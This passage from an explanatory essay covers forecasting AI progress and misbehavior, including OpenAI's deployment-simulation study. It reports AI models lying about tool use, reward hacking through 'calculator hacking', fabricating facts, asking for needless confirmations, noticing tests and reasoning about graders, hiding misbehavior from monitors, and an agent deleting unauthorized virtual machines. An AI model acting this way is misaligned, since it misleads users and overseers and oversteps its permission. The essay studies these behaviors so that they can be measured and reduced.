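Respondents had also put only a 30% chance on a model reaching OpenAI's "High" rating for biological and similar threats. Many argued that models would struggle to invent truly new threats, which seems to have been right. But a model could also reach that rating by giving enough help to people with only basic training, and respondents underestimated how much help models could give them.

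AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and attracted people who expected a lot from AI. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%. These views make it more surprising that the group underestimated revenue by so much.

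People who expected such machines after 2030 were slightly more accurate on the five technical tests than those who expected them sooner, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). The survey can't show how real skeptics would have done, because 90% of respondents expected these machines by 2040.

### Biological risk: better test scores, less help than expected

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. For one question, they forecast when an AI system would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well someone can find out why a virology experiment failed. Most of them expected this to happen after 2030. Testing with SecureBio then showed that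 OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

A second study found the opposite error. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete three basic tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report what 77 forecasters had predicted:

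| | All three tasks completed, internet only | With language models too |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

About 5 of 76 people succeeded without language models and about 4 of 77 succeeded with them. With numbers that small, the true success rate with the models could be between about 1% and 13%, but 27% is well outside that range. Superforecasters made the most accurate forecasts and virologists the least accurate, even though virologists know the work best. Parry and colleagues caution that this ranking comes from one noisy result.

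A model can answer questions about a failed experiment without being able to help a beginner keep cells alive for several weeks. So a forecaster could easily underestimate a model's test scores and still overestimate what people can do with it. People underestimated the virology score, but raising all forecasts about AI in response would have made the forecast for the laboratory trial worse.

The median expert in the first study put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists. By the time Parry and colleagues surveyed their forecasters, o3 had matched the top team. Before being told the trial's results, these forecasters still gave a median of 0.3% for a similar disaster in 2028. The second survey had a different mix of participants and a slightly broader definition of disaster. Even so, the unchanged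 figure is a reason not to assume that people will raise their estimates as far as they said they would once a condition comes true.

### An expert panel that may have expected progress too late

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces LEAP, a longer project also run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Every month since the summer of 2025, LEAP has surveyed computer scientists, economists, superforecasters, members of the public and others about AI's abilities and effects. Published accuracy scores for LEAP are hard to find, but one of its forecasts can already be compared with events.

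In results published in February 2026, panelists forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of how well AI systems predict real events. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably matched superforecasters. When AI would beat them was still an open question, but 2030 and 2033 already looked too late.

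Straight-line extrapolation did better here too. In October 2025 the institute extended the trend in language models' scores and estimated that they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, cites this estimate. The comparison is inexact because the systems that matched superforecasters in July used search tools and combinations of models, whereas the trend was based on simpler setups.

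The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a June wave of LEAP in which panelists forecast METR's time horizon. METR updates that figure regularly, so the forecasts will soon provide more evidence. Nobody can score AI Digest's 2026 survey in full yet because it covers the whole year.

### Betting on GPT-5 and Claude Mythos

Markets might do better than surveys because traders lose money when they are wrong. In August 2025, Accrue listed 12 contracts on which company would have the best AI model at the end of the month. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, and its high-reasoning version went straight to first place on Arena's leaderboard, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. But the contract on Google paid out, not the one on OpenAI.

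The most likely reason is that the rules used Arena's scores without the style adjustment, though later votes could also have changed the ranking. Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* lists traders who bought OpenAI's contract at average prices between 16 and 52 cents. Those prices show how much opinions varied, but they are undated, so they can't show whether the market was well calibrated before or after the launch.

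Traders have also bet on how well a particular new model would do. On June 8, 2026, Polymarket opened contracts on the coding score that the next Claude Mythos model would get when it first appeared on Arena. Early prices implied an 81% chance of at least 1520 and a 64% chance of at least 1530, according to Polymarket's *Will the next Claude Mythos model added to the Arena Leaderboard debut*. By the time total trading in the 1530 contract had grown from $16,000 to $59,000, prices implied a 97% chance of at least 1530 and a 3% chance of at least 1540, according to a later list on Polymarket. The 1530 contract paid out and the 1540 contract did not, according to Polymarket's *Claude Mythos*, so the score was in the 1530s.

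The early price of 64 cents gives a Brier score of 0.13, and the later price of 97 cents gives 0.0009. But the later price may not have been much of a forecast, because each contract settled on the score shown at noon the day after the model appeared, so people could still trade after seeing its first score. Tests of how well markets predict new models should use prices from before the model appears on the leaderboard.

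Traders had put very little money behind the early prices. When the 1530 contract was at 64 cents, only 115 people had traded, and many trades were for less than $20. Polymarket's *Claude Mythos* market on the model's general text score was even smaller. Its price implied a 23% chance of a score of at least 1500, but people had traded only $481 of that contract. The price later fell to a tenth of a cent, according to Polymarket's *Will next Claude Mythos debut on the Text Arena Leaderboard at 1500*. The contract on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June had attracted $1.75 million, so traders were much more interested in which company was ahead than in the details of a new model.

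*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* provides broader evidence on whether prices can be read as probabilities. Using data from Kalshi and Polymarket, *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that calibration varied with the subject, the time left until the answer and the size of the trades. The most consistent error was in politics, where prices were too close to 50%. A simple way to correct such an error is to multiply the log-odds by a constant b:

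ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × ln(price / (1 − price))

Here p is the corrected probability, and the price is in dollars. If b were 1.5, a contract at 70 cents would imply a probability of 78%. Estimating b for contracts on new AI models would take many separate launches, because all the contracts on one model's score depend on the same result. Until someone does this, there is no good reason to assume that these contracts have the same error as political ones.

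### What insiders know

Some traders know more than the public. Shortly before GPT-5 came out, Polymarket prices implied a 75% chance of a release by August 10, according to Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week*. People speculated that large purchases from new accounts came from insiders. OpenAI later fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company didn't say what the employee had bet on.

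Insider trading on AI launches may go well beyond one person. Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading* reports that the data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket accounts as suspicious, based on trading patterns. The positions clustered around events such as the launches of GPT-5 and the video tool Sora. *ForesightFlow* (2026) concludes that informed trading is common enough to matter on decentralized prediction markets in general.

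Insider trading is unfair to other traders, but it can make prices more accurate. Polymarket and Kalshi have courted people with inside information for this reason, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Employees can make a price more accurate only if they know something about the answer, such as a launch date or a test score their company has already measured. Nobody at OpenAI knows in advance how often a model will delete files without permission once millions of people are using it, so a market's success at predicting launch dates is weak evidence that it could predict misbehavior.

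### Can AI systems do the forecasting?

If AI systems forecast as well as the best people, a developer could get hundreds of forecasts for each candidate model at little cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system looks up recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

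Half of the questions on ForecastBench come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. A test for a difference in accuracy between Cassi AI's system and superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data are compatible with equal accuracy or with a modest lead for either side.

The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024 and the AI systems answered later questions, which weakens the comparison. The institute adjusts for how hard each question was, but acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable as time passes. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, says that doing well on many questions depends more on access to data than on judgment. The institute had planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

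*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a more serious objection. On market questions, forecasters could see the market's price from ten days before their forecasts were due. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than they would have by submitting that price, and none did clearly better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The two contenders for first place, Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median, came closest, but each improved on the price only slightly, if at all.

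ForecastBench also ran some simple models on the same questions with and without the market price. Its scale is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so someone who always answers 50% scores 50. The median run scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but copying the price would have scored about 70.9. These models couldn't search for news, so better systems would presumably score higher without a price. Still, most questions about a candidate model's behavior have no market price, so high scores on ForecastBench's market questions are weak evidence of how well an AI system would forecast that behavior.

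Metaculus runs a stricter comparison, in which people and AI systems forecast the same future events at about the same time. From January to April 2026, ten of its professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems answered 99 questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* compares the two teams using 100 × ln(AI team's probability / professionals' probability), where each probability is the one the team gave to what happened. The average was −1.25, which is equivalent to the AI team giving the right answer about 59.3% on a yes-or-no question where the professionals gave it 60%.

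The gap wasn't statistically significant, and it had shrunk quickly. In the second quarter of 2025 the average was −20.0, equivalent to 49% against the professionals' 60%. Still, nine of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system. Most of the leading systems whose makers answered a survey used GPT-5.4, which came out well before GPT-6 Astra, so the results probably understate what AI systems could do by December.

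Earlier claims that AI had caught up with human forecasters came mostly from backtests, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, backtests deserve less trust because the model may have read about the outcome during training, and its searches may turn up articles written after the event. Developers can also use people and AI systems together. In a study of 991 people cited in the same review, those with help from GPT-4 Turbo forecast 24% to 28% more accurately.

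### Predicting scientific advances

New frontier models often depend on scientific advances, and one test suggests that AI systems are poor at predicting those. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 4,760 scientific results from January 2024 to March 2026 into questions. When asked whether an advance would occur by a given date, GPT-5.4 was right 49.1% of the time. None of the six models did much better than chance, and all did worse than the 57% they would have got by always answering No.

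The way the researchers built the questions may explain much of this poor result. They made many of the questions whose correct answer was "No" by changing a detail of a real result. In one pair, GPT-5.4 had to tell a true finding about a class of painkillers in mice from a version in which the drugs didn't strengthen or prolong pain relief. A model could have a good sense of where a field is heading and still fail to make such distinctions. GPT-5.4 was also right only about 50% of the time on results published before its training data ended, so lack of foresight can't be the whole explanation.

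The models also predicted that advances would come later than they did, by an average of 9.5 months for GPT-5.4 and 12.6 months for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of this error comes from the choice of cases, which included only advances that had appeared by March 2026 and left out ideas that will take longer or never work. Even a calibrated forecaster would look too pessimistic when judged only on successes. The 2022 human forecasts of AI progress don't have this flaw, because the organizers wrote the questions before anyone knew the answers.

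GPT-5.4 was much better at picking out a method that would lead to an advance than at proposing one. It chose the right method from four options 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When it had to propose a method itself, an automated grader gave its answers only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to the method that worked. If the same holds for failures of AI models, a safety team should write its own list of ways a candidate model might go wrong before asking an AI system which are most likely.

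## Predicting how often a new model will misbehave

Once a safety team has listed the ways a candidate model might go wrong, it needs to estimate how often each will happen. Panels and markets have little evidence for such estimates, but a developer has millions of past conversations between people and its earlier models. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether rerunning such conversations with a candidate model predicts how often it will misbehave after release.

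### How deployment simulation works

Take GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026 as the successor to GPT-5.2. Simulating its deployment takes five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with GPT-5.2. Cut each one off after a user's message and discard the rest.
2. Have GPT-5.4 write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. Search the new replies with an automated auditor for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
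4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehavior, old or new, and measure how often it occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, grade real GPT-5.4 conversations in the same way and compare.

Williams and colleagues write this simulation as 5.4 → 5.2, with the model that writes the replies on the left and the source of the conversations on the right. A developer can also run 5.2 → 5.2, in which GPT-5.2 writes new replies in its own old conversations. The developer already knows how often GPT-5.2 misbehaved in them, so any difference between that rate and the simulated rate is an error in the simulation.

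The candidate model writes only one new reply per conversation, so the method can't show how users would respond to the model over a long exchange. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Of the 20 categories it tracked, 11 were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search. GPT-5 graded the replies. The sample left out business customers, programmers using OpenAI's models through other software, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI train on their data, so the rates describe ordinary chat.

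The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on March 6, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on April 20. They first looked at the outcomes on April 21, so they had not seen the results when they revised the forecasts. The revised forecasts still came too late to inform a decision about release.

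### Measuring the error

The main measure of error is a ratio. For a forecast rate r₁ and an observed rate r₂, it is

Error = max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁)

A forecast of 10 per 100,000 is off by a factor of 2 whether the true rate is 5 or 20 per 100,000. Measuring error as a ratio suits rare events because going from 1 to 10 cases per 100,000 is a much bigger change in a model than going from 301 to 310.

A ratio is useless when one of the rates is zero. Williams and colleagues avoid this with Jeffreys smoothing, which estimates the rate from K cases in N replies as

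(K + ½) / (N + 1)

This amounts to adding half a case of misbehavior and half a case of good behavior to the data. Suppose a simulation of 200,000 replies contains no misbehavior and 200,000 real replies contain four cases. The raw ratio of real to simulated misbehavior is infinite, but the smoothed ratio is 4.5/0.5, or 9.

Laplace smoothing, an older method, adds a whole case of each instead, which would give 5/1, or 5. The size of the error therefore depends a lot on the choice of smoothing for very rare behaviors, but the choice makes almost no difference when the counts are 200 and 400.

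### Successes and failures

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing method, which tests each model on conversations that made earlier models misbehave. These adversarial prompts cover nine kinds of disallowed content. Over three launches, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the adversarial prompts did so in seven (54%).

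That gap is less impressive than it looks. Three of the adversarial prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where the models never failed a prompt, so the scores showed no change. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the prompts seven. Only four of the 13 cases came from the blind GPT-5.4 forecasts. With small changes included, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

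Forecast and observed rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of launch and category. But any method that roughly identifies which behaviors are common will have a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4, for example, concealed its uncertainty 247 times per 100,000 replies and gave unsafe help with self-harm about four times. Across the 20 published GPT-5.4 rates, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

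The simulation did not beat the previous-rate baseline overall, which uses those old rates as its predictions. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a test of whether it was better). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9.

It would be a mistake to conclude that forecasters should use the simulation whenever rates are about to change a lot. The baseline's error is the size of the change, so picking out the big changes afterwards picks out the baseline's worst failures. Before release, a forecaster can see only where the two methods disagree. In eight categories, the simulated rate differed from GPT-5.2's by a factor of at least 1.5 (all rates are per 100,000 replies):

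| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2's rate | Simulation | GPT-5.4's actual rate | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Simulation |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | Simulation |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | Simulation |
| Mentioning that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | Simulation |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | Old rate |
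| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | Old rate |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | Old rate |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | Old rate |

Each method was closer in four cases. A large disagreement is therefore a reason to investigate, but the forecaster can't tell from it which number to believe.

The overall result also depends heavily on one behavior, fabricating facts. Williams and colleagues scored the two methods with a version of the log score that gives more weight to common behaviors. As a result, being off by a factor of 2.5 on fabricated facts worsened the simulation's score more than being off by a factor of 21 on calculator hacking. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average score.

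OpenAI also has trouble measuring this category. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) raises the possibility that removing personal details from conversations creates false positives in the category, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the category's automated judge as less precise. A typing error initially gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the simulation look better until Williams and colleagues corrected it. The two methods seem to have been about equally good for GPT-5.4.

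Williams and colleagues publish the numbers for 38 of their forecasts. Ten were wrong by more than a factor of two and, worryingly, all ten were too low.

### The calculator hacking forecast

In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI considers this a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what its developer intended.

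The habit was the only new kind of misbehavior that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT over the period. Their auditor found it in a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment, so OpenAI could have caught it before release. That is encouraging, but it is a single success with a fairly common behavior. For GPT-5.4, the auditor found nothing new in real conversations either. It should have caught anything that occurred more than about once in 35,000 replies, assuming it never misses a behavior with at least ten examples in the sample.

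Two launches later, the simulation badly underestimated the same behavior. The forecast for GPT-5.4 implied 17 cases per million replies, but the real rate was 352. A team relying on the forecast would have expected the rate to fall sharply from GPT-5.2's 110 per million, but it more than tripled.

To find out why, Williams and colleagues ran one more simulation after the release, 5.4 → 5.4, which put GPT-5.4 into its own real conversations. This splits the error in two:

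Forecast / actual = (5.4 → 5.2) / (5.4 → 5.4) × (5.4 → 5.4) / actual

In the first ratio, only the conversations change, while the model and the simulated environment stay the same. This ratio measures how much error came from people using GPT-5.4 differently from GPT-5.2. In the second, the conversations match and only the environment differs, for instance because a simulated tool doesn't work like the real one. The two errors can cancel, so the forecast would be right by luck if the old conversations halved the rate and the simulated environment doubled it.

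For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, no category would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. The calculator hacking estimate was wrong by a factor of 21, so the environment accounts for a factor of at least eight in that error. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they used different software from the kind that runs ChatGPT, a problem they have since fixed. Such a difference could suppress calculator hacking, which requires a working browser tool.

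If Williams and colleagues are right, better engineering will remove most of the large errors. Changes in how people use a model are harder to deal with because nobody can observe them before release. These changes were small in this study, but the four models belonged to one series and people used them in much the same way. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work for a model that can take new kinds of action.

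Misbehavior rates also change over time for a single model. The typical variation between weeks of one model's use was larger than the typical change from one model to the next, although the biggest changes came with new models. OpenAI adjusted its instructions to the models during these periods, which may explain some of the variation. Whatever the cause, a forecaster should take both the conversations and the baseline from the predecessor's most recent weeks.

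### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort the results. This is one of the main reasons to prefer real conversations to invented ones.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.2's work looks like it came from a test. They showed transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. The copy labeled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.38% of real ones. In most of the real conversations it labeled as tests, users were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

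The traditional tests had obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. But recognizing a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2 wrote in its private reasoning that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how someone would grade or monitor it in 62% to 76% of those samples, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. The simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on all three measures.

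Simulations of coding agents have been less convincing. When OpenAI reran employees' coding tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them. The figure was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks, and 0.76% in the original work by a mix of models. To check whether test awareness explained Astra's better behavior, OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

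That check can detect only the awareness that a model writes down. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning reveals misbehavior less often than Sol's does. The monitor in this simulation relied on the models' reasoning to identify misbehavior, so some of Astra's apparent improvement could be due to the monitor missing more of its misbehavior.

In an online discussion of the study by Williams and colleagues, one participant explained that models tend to mention tests when a tool returns an error or a file has unexpectedly changed. This also happens in real use, so some evaluation awareness would remain even in a perfect simulation.

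### Simulating the tools

Coding agents are also harder to simulate because they act on things outside the conversation. A single task can involve hundreds of steps in which the agent reads files, runs programs or contacts other services. It is often impossible to recreate all of these as they were during the original task, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

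OpenAI therefore uses another language model to make up the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues developed the method on about 120,000 of their colleagues' coding tasks and gave the tool simulator four kinds of help:

- the record of the original task, so that it can repeat a result when the agent makes the same request
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it can run commands
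- a searchable collection of past tool requests and responses
- access to online services that lets it read but not change anything

GPT-5.4 judged pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulated record 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no help and 49.5% of the time when it had all four kinds of help. Random guessing would give 50%. The rate was 42% in the later simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol and about the same for GPT-6 Astra, but by then the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, which may simply be better at spotting simulated records.

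A simulation can fool a judge and still produce the wrong rate of misbehavior. Rerunning a model on its own tasks checks the rate more directly. When OpenAI did this with GPT-5.4, the simulated rates roughly matched the real ones within the margin of error.

OpenAI has also used the method to make one forecast that later monitoring supported. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicted from a simulation that the model would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of employees' real work showed an increase of similar size. In one case, a user had authorized the model to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it picked three others, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working files without asking.

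### Forecasts since GPT-5.4

A forecasting method improves only if someone checks its forecasts against results, and OpenAI has found this difficult. In April 2026 it published simulated rates of misbehavior for GPT-5.5 but called the method experimental and sometimes significantly biased. By July it had changed the simulation too much to compare those forecasts fairly with what happened, and it promised to make such comparisons a priority. Its main safety and alignment chapters on GPT-6 Astra, published in September, include a simulation of employees' coding but don't compare the July forecasts with results. GPT-5.4 appears to be the only launch for which OpenAI has published both blind forecasts and a full set of results.

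The harassment forecasts show how much a change in measurement can matter. The forecast rate fell by more than 80%, from about 56 violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5 in April to 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Most of that drop probably came from the change in method, because OpenAI found no significant difference in harassment when it simulated both models with the July method.

OpenAI now bases its forecasts on the difference between simulations of the old and new models, so that faults affecting both equally cancel out. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and falls of roughly 40% in harmful responses about mental health, about 30% in false claims to have finished a task, and 10% in concealed uncertainty. OpenAI tested each category at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests. With about 20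 categories, around two would appear significant by chance, so one or two of these four changes may not be real.

OpenAI also reran GPT-5.5 on its own conversations to check the new simulation. The median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for deception and similar behavior. Several errors in the second group were too large to be chance. The July simulation contained no calculator hacking, which is good news if OpenAI has fixed the fault that hid this behavior in GPT-5.4. Because of that earlier fault, it would be wise to wait for the real rate.

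Companies that build products on other developers' models can use simulation for the more modest purpose of catching bad versions early. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer service agents in simulated conversations before customers use them. Nubank doesn't try to reproduce real use exactly. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the tests have caught failed tool requests and a faulty configuration. But a batch of 100 is too small to estimate how often rare misbehavior occurs, because a fault has to occur in about 3% of conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

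### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators can't see users' private conversations with a developer's models, so Williams and colleagues repeated their simulations with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote.

Predictions based on 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat predictions correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is useful for spotting large differences between models but too unreliable for close comparisons.

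Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, examined where public chat data fails to predict a model's behavior. About two thirds of the conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. For six behaviors that mostly arise when a model uses tools or works through long tasks, they report prediction errors about 37 times those for other behaviors. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 that they give for misaligned behavior in general. Even so, WildChat conversations reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the real rate.

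Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behavior only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

A public collection also lets evaluators compare models from different developers. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. Behavior in everyday chat may help predict behavior when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday faults, in which case the agreement would be weak evidence about dangerous behavior. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. They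 also acknowledge that a judge made by OpenAI may favor OpenAI's models.

### When to use the predecessor's rate

The two methods work better together than either does alone. A forecaster can take the predecessor's observed rate and multiply it by the change between two simulations:

Forecast = observed old rate × (simulated new rate / simulated old rate)

For hate, GPT-5.2's observed rate was 17.8 per 100,000. The simulated rates were 14.3 for GPT-5.2 and 25.1 for GPT-5.4, a rise of 76%. Applying that rise to GPT-5.2's observed rate gives a combined forecast of 17.8 × 1.76, or about 31. GPT-5.4's actual rate was 39.0, which is closer to the combined forecast than to the simulated rate of 25.1 or the old rate of 17.8.

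Williams and colleagues' figures for disallowed content allow a comparison over 27 changes from one model to the next:

| Forecast | Median error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor's observed rate | 1.47 | 18 |
| Simulated rate of the new model | 1.55 | 4 |
| Observed rate × simulated change | 1.42 | 10 |
| The same, but ignoring simulated falls | 1.35 | 10 |

The last row does best on the median because simulated rises have been more reliable than simulated falls. All six simulated rises of at least 1.5-fold were followed by a real rise. Only four of the six simulated falls of that size were followed by a real fall, and one of those real falls was tiny. The errors of 10 and 18 are both for extremism in GPT-5.1. They are large because GPT-5 had almost no cases, and multiplying a rate near zero gives another rate near zero.

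These figures suggest basing the forecast on the predecessor's observed rate over its most recent weeks. If the simulation shows a rise, and roughly reproduces the predecessor's own rate, the forecast is the observed rate scaled up by the same factor. If the simulation shows a fall, the forecast stays at the observed rate until real conversations confirm the improvement. If the predecessor had only a handful of cases or none, the forecast is the simulated rate itself, since simulation is the only one of these methods that can reveal a new kind of misbehavior.

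A developer that ignored falls predicted by simulation would have missed a real drop of more than half in GPT-5.4's needless requests for confirmation. The differences in the table are also small, and the rule of ignoring falls was fitted to the same data, so it needs testing on later launches. If a developer's simulations predict falls accurately over several releases, the developer should start to believe them.

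Neither method is enough for a model that can take new kinds of actions, because old conversations give it no chance to take them. The forecaster then has to rely on a reference class of similar launches. Simulation also can't measure failures that occur less often than about once in 200,000 messages, a limit OpenAI gives for its own experiments, and the most severe failures may be far rarer.

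## Pricing severe failures that have not yet been observed

Suppose testers run a million conversations with a candidate model and find no severe failures. The observed rate is zero, but an insurer would still charge to cover the model. A forecaster has to estimate how common severe failures could still be, and an insurer or developer then has to decide how much money to set aside for them.

### What a clean test rules out

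If the model fails with probability p in each conversation, the chance of n conversations without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, a clean test rules out any failure rate that would have produced such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

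p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about three per million after a million conversations without a failure. A model at that bound would fail about 300 times in the next hundred million conversations. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. Such a failure has only about a 10% chance (1 − e^−0.1) of appearing in a test of one million.

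Smoothing the data gives a best guess instead of an upper bound. Jeffreys smoothing, which adds half a failure to the data, predicts 50 failures in the next hundred million conversations, and Laplace smoothing predicts 100. The test recorded no failures, so its results can't show which method is better.

The record of comparable models can help a forecaster estimate how often a new model will fail severely. Suppose such models failed severely once in 10 million conversations on average, and the forecaster gives that record as much weight as five million conversations with the new model. At that rate, five million conversations count as half a failure. The test of the new model adds a million conversations with no severe failures. The estimate is then 0.5 failures in six million conversations, or about eight in the next hundred million.

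### What breaks the rule of three

The rule assumes that conversations are independent, that real use resembles the test, and that the detector catches every failure.

Conversations are not independent if the same people keep asking about the same things. If 50,000 people supplied the million conversations and each asked 20 versions of one question, the test may provide little more evidence than 50,000 independent trials. The upper bound could then be as high as 60 failures per million.

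A test that differs only slightly from real use can miss many failures. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave small models many versions of school mathematics problems. In a problem about juggling balls, roughly 82% of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came when one of the fractions was 2/7. A test without that fraction would have missed most of the errors.

Rewording a request can also change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* when they had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models that would answer them. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5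 in a thousand for the worst of the 25 versions. The first figure is too small to check by ordinary sampling, but even a much smaller change would invalidate the bound.

A detector that catches only 30% of failures raises the upper bound from 3/n to 3/(0.3n), or ten per million after a million conversations. In their audit of about 700,000 real conversations, Williams and colleagues partly allowed for missed failures, and also for the chance of several new behaviors at once. Their threshold was therefore about 29 per million, compared with four under the rule of three. Adjustments of this kind do not account for a model that hides its misbehavior from the detector.

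### Forecasting from near misses

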